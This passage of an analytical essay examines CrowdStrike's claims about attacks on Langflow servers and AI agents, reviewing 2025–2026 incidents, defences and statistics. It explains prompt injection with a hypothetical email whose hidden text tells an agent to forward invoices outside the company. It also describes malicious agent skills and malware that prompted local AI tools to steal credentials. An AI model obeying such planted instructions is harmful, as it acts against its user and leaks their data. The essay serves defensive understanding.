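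In July 2026, Sysdig described another attack that began on a Langflow server. The attacker, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, had used a language model to run an entire extortion campaign. The model got in through CVE-2025-3248, the flaw that Langflow had fixed in March 2025. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026), it then took cloud and AI-provider credentials, moved on to other systems and destroyed a production database. Sysdig called the system beyond Langflow the "intended target", so Langflow was useful to the attacker mainly as a way to reach it. This attacker did use AI to get in without a login, as CrowdStrike's blog post had wrongly said of the 2025 attacks.

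A similar report followed in November. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for leaked credentials and used them to enter organisations. According to posts on X collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a regularly updated page on the flaw, VulnCheck saw an attacker using an IP address from this campaign break into a Langflow decoy. The attacker reportedly sought AI-provider and cloud keys and found a way to decrypt them. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Clark found in May.

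Opportunistic attacks also continued. In a September 2026 post, also on Intruder's page, GreyNoise reported thousands of attempts to exploit two Langflow flaws "inside ordinary commodity crawling", the routine mass scanning of the internet. Attacks on other AI software show the same mixture. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes both credential theft and cryptocurrency mining on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM.

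CrowdStrike's inference was therefore premature in 2025 but partly right by late 2026. Some attackers now seek out AI tools for the keys and connections those tools hold, while others will use any server they can break into.

### Protecting a Langflow server

Owners should update Langflow, but the safe version has changed several times. Version 1.3.0 fixed the 2025 flaw but is now badly out of date. On 28 October 2026, IBM, which now owns Langflow, disclosed two more critical flaws that attackers can exploit without an account. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Langflow* that these flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that only 1.13.0 protects against them.

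Updates alone may come too late, because organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a fix, according to Sysdig, and attackers needed only the 20 hours seen in March 2026. Keeping the server off the open internet gives owners more time. If outsiders must reach it, Sunkavally suggests an isolated network or a separate company login in front of the tool. Clark also recommends limiting outgoing connections to the models and databases that the agents need, which would make it harder for malware to contact its operator.

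Updating Langflow does not cancel keys that an attacker has already copied, so anyone who ran a vulnerable server on the internet should also replace every key it could reach. The update also may not remove the scheduled tasks and altered login settings that CrowdStrike found, so owners need to check for those separately.

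## The claim that AI agents are a new attack surface

CrowdStrike generalized from the Langflow attacks to AI tools as a whole, predicting in its report that attackers would target these tools more often as businesses adopted them, and that trusted AI tools would become "the next insider threat". Adam Meyers made the fullest case in the press release, saying, "Every AI agent is a superhuman identity: autonomous, fast, and deeply integrated". He added that attackers treat agents as they treat cloud consoles and privileged accounts (those with an administrator's powers).

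The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents hold credentials and can reach many systems.
2. They act fast, without a person approving each step.
3. Attackers already go after the software that people use to build agents.
4. Organisations should therefore protect agents as they protect privileged accounts.

This conclusion requires agents to be valuable and exposed, but not new. Any program a company installs adds to its attack surface. To call agents a new kind of target, CrowdStrike would have to show that attackers can do something to an agent that they can't do to other software.

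### What agents share with other software

Companies had non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that software uses, long before they had AI agents. A nightly backup program, for example, may log in with an account that can read every file in the company. A CrowdStrike product announcement lists agents alongside these older service accounts.

An agent can access only what its owner allows. One that searches public websites and holds no credentials gives an attacker very little to steal, so the claim about "every AI agent" is too broad. CrowdStrike gives no figures on how much access agents usually have. But people want agents that can act on other systems, so many agents will hold valuable credentials, as Langflow servers do.

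Other software can have as much access and as little supervision as AI agents. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, the automated pipelines that test and deploy a company's code can change live software and reach cloud accounts, often with long-lived credentials and little monitoring. In March 2026, a criminal group called ALTERED SPIDER replaced the code in a popular pipeline component with a program that steals credentials. Any organisation whose pipeline fetched the altered versions ran that program, whether or not the organisation used AI agents.

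Pipelines also run in seconds without approval, but a programmer wrote their steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own. When CrowdStrike (2026) announced another product for agents in September, it argued that companies' identity systems suit people and "predictable workloads". The company has a commercial interest in this distinction, but the distinction is real. The owner of a payroll program can list the few files it needs and treat any other access as suspicious. An assistant that drafts a contract in the morning and investigates a software fault in the afternoon needs wider access, and behaviour that looks odd may just be part of its current task. Owners can reduce the risk by requiring approval for payments or deletions, so not every agent is as autonomous as Meyers suggests.

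The premise about attackers had the least support in 2025. The Langflow attackers broke into servers, but CrowdStrike did not report that they hijacked any agents. Even so, CrowdStrike wrote in the subheading of its press release that "threat actors exploit AI agents".

Meyers's comparison with privileged accounts supports his advice but weakens the claim that agents are a new attack surface. If attackers go after agents in the same way as cloud consoles, defenders already know much of what to do. CrowdStrike itself called the threats that come with AI integration "not fundamentally novel" in its *2026 Global Threat Report*, though it expected them to make a larger attack surface harder to secure.

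### Prompt injection

The best argument that agents are different is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the agent does so, it uses only the permissions its owner gave it, and the attacker gets the invoices without stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the server.

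An ordinary mail program would only display that text. A language model receives both the employee's request and the email as text and has to work out which instructions to follow, which makes the problem hard to fix completely. Langflow's developers could close the 2025 flaw by requiring a login, but a mail agent has to read messages from strangers to do its job. Its developers can label outside text as untrusted, train the model to ignore instructions in it, and filter suspicious messages. These measures all depend on how a model or filter interprets the text, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until a version gets through.

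Limits outside the model are more dependable because they still work when the model follows the wrong instructions. If the mail server blocks the agent's messages to anyone outside the company, the hidden text can't make the agent email the invoices to the attacker. Such limits also make the agent less useful, and an attacker may still misuse the remaining actions, for example by having the agent send a false message to a colleague.

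People also follow instructions in deceptive emails, which is why phishing works. An agent has that weakness along with a service account's speed and stored credentials, a combination that older software lacked.

CrowdStrike did not make this argument in 2025. The report's section on AI contains no case of prompt injection. CrowdStrike comes closest when discussing OverWatch's own detection models, where it says attackers use "model poisoning and prompt engineering" to make AI treat malicious code as safe. Model poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, so the attack happens before anyone relies on the model. CrowdStrike gives no example of this either.

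By February 2026, CrowdStrike could describe one reported case of prompt injection. Attackers had hidden text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorted incoming mail, making the message more likely to get past it. CrowdStrike acknowledged that such techniques had not yet shown "consistent effectiveness at scale". This attack was also less ambitious than the invoice theft in the example above, because it only required a filter to misjudge one message rather than an agent to act for the attackers.

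CrowdStrike sometimes uses "prompt injection" more loosely. A document about its AI security product says that a state-backed attacker used prompt injection to "jailbreak" a model and automate attacks around the world. This appears to refer to the Claude Code campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers ran the tool themselves. A jailbreak gets a model past its developer's restrictions for the person using it, while prompt injection makes the model act against that person's interests. The campaign is therefore evidence that attackers use agents, not that they hijack victims' agents.

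### Four ways to attack one agent

An AI agent might read a company's email and hold a key to the cloud storage where it files invoices. An attacker could target it in at least four ways.

| Route | What the attacker does | Main defence | Peculiar to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Exploits a flaw in the server that runs the agent | Install updates and keep the server off the open internet | No |
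| Stolen key | Copies the cloud key and uses it from another computer | Give the key few permissions, replace it often and watch for unusual use | No |
| Input | Sends an email with hidden instructions | Restrict the agent's actions and require approval for risky ones | Yes |
| Poisoned package | Puts malicious code in a component that the agent's software downloads | Check the source of each component and approve new versions before installing them | No |

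Only the input attack is specific to AI. If the agent were replaced with a conventional script that looks for invoice numbers and files the attachments, the server flaw, the stolen key and the poisoned package would work just as well. The hidden instructions would do nothing, because the script doesn't treat sentences as commands.

According to CrowdStrike, in the third quarter of 2025 someone published a fake version of the connector that lets agents use Postmark, an email service. The fake connector forwarded users' emails to the attacker, who didn't need to deceive the language model.

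CrowdStrike also tested what people do with stolen credentials. After attackers spread a credential-stealing program through 690 software packages in November 2025, the company left credentials in a public GitHub repository as bait. One person who found them explored the account and then tried to run Anthropic's Claude 3 model in seven cloud regions.

Some attacks combine these routes. CrowdStrike's *AIDR*, a post about the same AI security product, describes an attack in early 2026 on ClawHub, a site where people share add-ons called "skills" for the OpenClaw agent. Agents that used a malicious skill silently sent data to the attackers. A skill can contain written instructions as well as code, so a company that checks only the code may miss the attack.

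Narrow permissions help against all four routes. They won't keep an intruder off a vulnerable server, but they limit what the intruder can reach from it. Meyers's advice is therefore sound even for attacks that don't involve language models.

### The forecast a year later

CrowdStrike predicted that attackers would target more AI tools, and they soon did. But the cases CrowdStrike published in 2026 vary widely in how closely they relate to agents.

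In August 2025, the month CrowdStrike released its report, an unidentified attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool that programmers use to build software. The code searched the victim's machine for AI command-line tools such as Claude and Gemini, then prompted them to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Under the heading "Prompts are the New Malware", CrowdStrike's February 2026 press release described this as attackers "injecting malicious prompts" at more than 90 organisations.

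The heading is misleading, because conventional malware delivered the prompts. The attacker got in through a poisoned package and then prompted the AI tools as their user would. CrowdStrike says in the full report that more than 90 customers were running the malicious code, but not how often the tools followed the prompts. The case does show a new danger, since malware can now use an AI tool already on the machine to do part of its work.

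In January and February 2026, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, the group behind the North Korean job scheme, attacked cryptocurrency and blockchain companies through an AI coding environment that CrowdStrike does not name. The group created software projects that looked genuine but contained hidden scripts, which the coding environment ran automatically when a developer opened the project. The group exploited developers' interest in AI tools, but the scripts ran through the environment's terminal or task runner, and CrowdStrike doesn't report that the group manipulated a language model.

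In June, STARDUST CHOLLIMA, another North Korean group, added a malicious component to at least 131 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI software. The attackers had contacted a Mastra employee on LinkedIn and persuaded them to click a malicious link during a video call. CrowdStrike (2026) at one point called the packages "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks" in the press release for the 2026 edition, but Mastra is a single framework. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many organisations installed the altered packages.

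The Mastra and Langflow attacks both hit software for building AI systems. But in March, STARDUST CHOLLIMA had also poisoned Axios, a general-purpose package for sending web requests. The group may choose software simply because many developers install it, as they now do with AI frameworks.

In the May 2026 case, the attacker started with a key to a victim's cloud account. The attacker checked what the account could do and found that it could not yet run AI models, because nobody had filled in a form the provider required. The attacker created a session with administrator powers, probably used it to submit the form, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests to the models in two minutes before the provider's limits took effect. Most of the requests probably came from the attacker's customers, who were using the models at the victim's expense. CrowdStrike calls this "LLMjacking".

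In a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that the campaign had a "large-scale financial and operational impact", but it did not publish the victim's bill. The requests produced many kinds of error message, so the attacker got fewer than 200,000 useful answers. The campaign did not involve an AI agent. The attacker used a stolen account to access AI models at someone else's expense, as earlier attackers had done to mine cryptocurrency.

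For the 2026 edition, CrowdStrike classified its AI-related observations using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques that involve AI. The most common technique for getting in was still the use of stolen or misused accounts, as in intrusions generally, followed by poisoned AI software. Techniques for gaining access to a model made up 16% of the ATLAS techniques CrowdStrike observed, and techniques for disrupting or misusing AI systems made up 8%. These are shares of techniques, not of break-ins, and CrowdStrike gives no totals.

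Prompt injection does not appear in CrowdStrike's chart of the most common ATLAS techniques. It may be rare, but it would also be hard for the company to detect. CrowdStrike's sensor records programs, files and network connections, which can easily expose a cryptocurrency miner. An agent that forwards an email on an attacker's instructions uses its normal software and login, so its activity may look like ordinary work.

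### The "2.5 times" figure

The 2026 edition also reports that OverWatch found AI agents were triggering detection leads, or activity that looks suspicious enough to examine, at 2.5 times the rate of people. The figure measures how often agents set off alarms, not how often they are attacked, and an agent can set off an alarm while following its owner's orders. In the example that CrowdStrike calls representative, a company had assigned its agent to share internal project files with colleagues.

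OverWatch has 14 million leads a day and sends customers 36,000 notifications a year, or about one for every 140,000 leads. This ratio is not an exact measure of false alarms, because several leads can belong to one incident. CyberScoop reasonably described the extra signals from agents as noise. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) went too far in calling agents "the leading source of risky behavior" on company computers, because most leads turn out not to need a warning.

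CrowdStrike published the figure in three versions that mean different things. Suppose leads triggered by people rose by 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100:

- In the full report, CrowdStrike compares the current levels, so agents would trigger 2,750 leads.
- In the press release, CrowdStrike says that leads from agents "grew at 2.5x the rate", which would mean growth of 25%. They could have risen from only 100 to 125.
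- In the blog post, CrowdStrike writes "2.5x more", which literally means 3.5 times as many, or 3,850.

The full report's version is probably correct. CyberScoop also reports 2.5 signals from agents for each one from a person, and quotes Meyers as saying agents had "surged past human triggers". According to Expert Insights, the figure covers the first quarter of 2026.

CrowdStrike does not say how many agents or people it monitored, so the figure can't show whether an agent is more likely than an employee to do something suspicious. The number of leads would rise if companies used more agents. The figure does support CrowdStrike's narrower point in the blog post that all this activity makes an attack harder to distinguish from an agent's normal work.

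### Comparing 2026 with 2025

The 2026 edition can't show how fast attacks on AI systems are growing, partly because CrowdStrike began counting automated attacks as well as interactive intrusions. CrowdStrike reported about 4% more intrusions, after a 27% rise the year before, and attributed the slowdown to attackers investing in more complex campaigns. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) rightly cautions that the change in scope affects the comparison between the two years.

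CrowdStrike does not say whether it recounted the previous year's intrusions to include automated attacks. If it did, the 4% rise is a fair comparison, but the 27% measures something else. If it did not, interactive intrusions may have fallen. For example, if there were 100 interactive intrusions in the first year and 104 intrusions in the second, 10 of them automated, interactive intrusions would have fallen to 94.

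The wider scope matters for AI because poisoned packages can spread without a human operator, and the 2025 statistics would have excluded such attacks. CrowdStrike also published no ATLAS breakdown in 2025, so the 16% for access to models and the 8% for disruption and misuse can't be compared with earlier figures.
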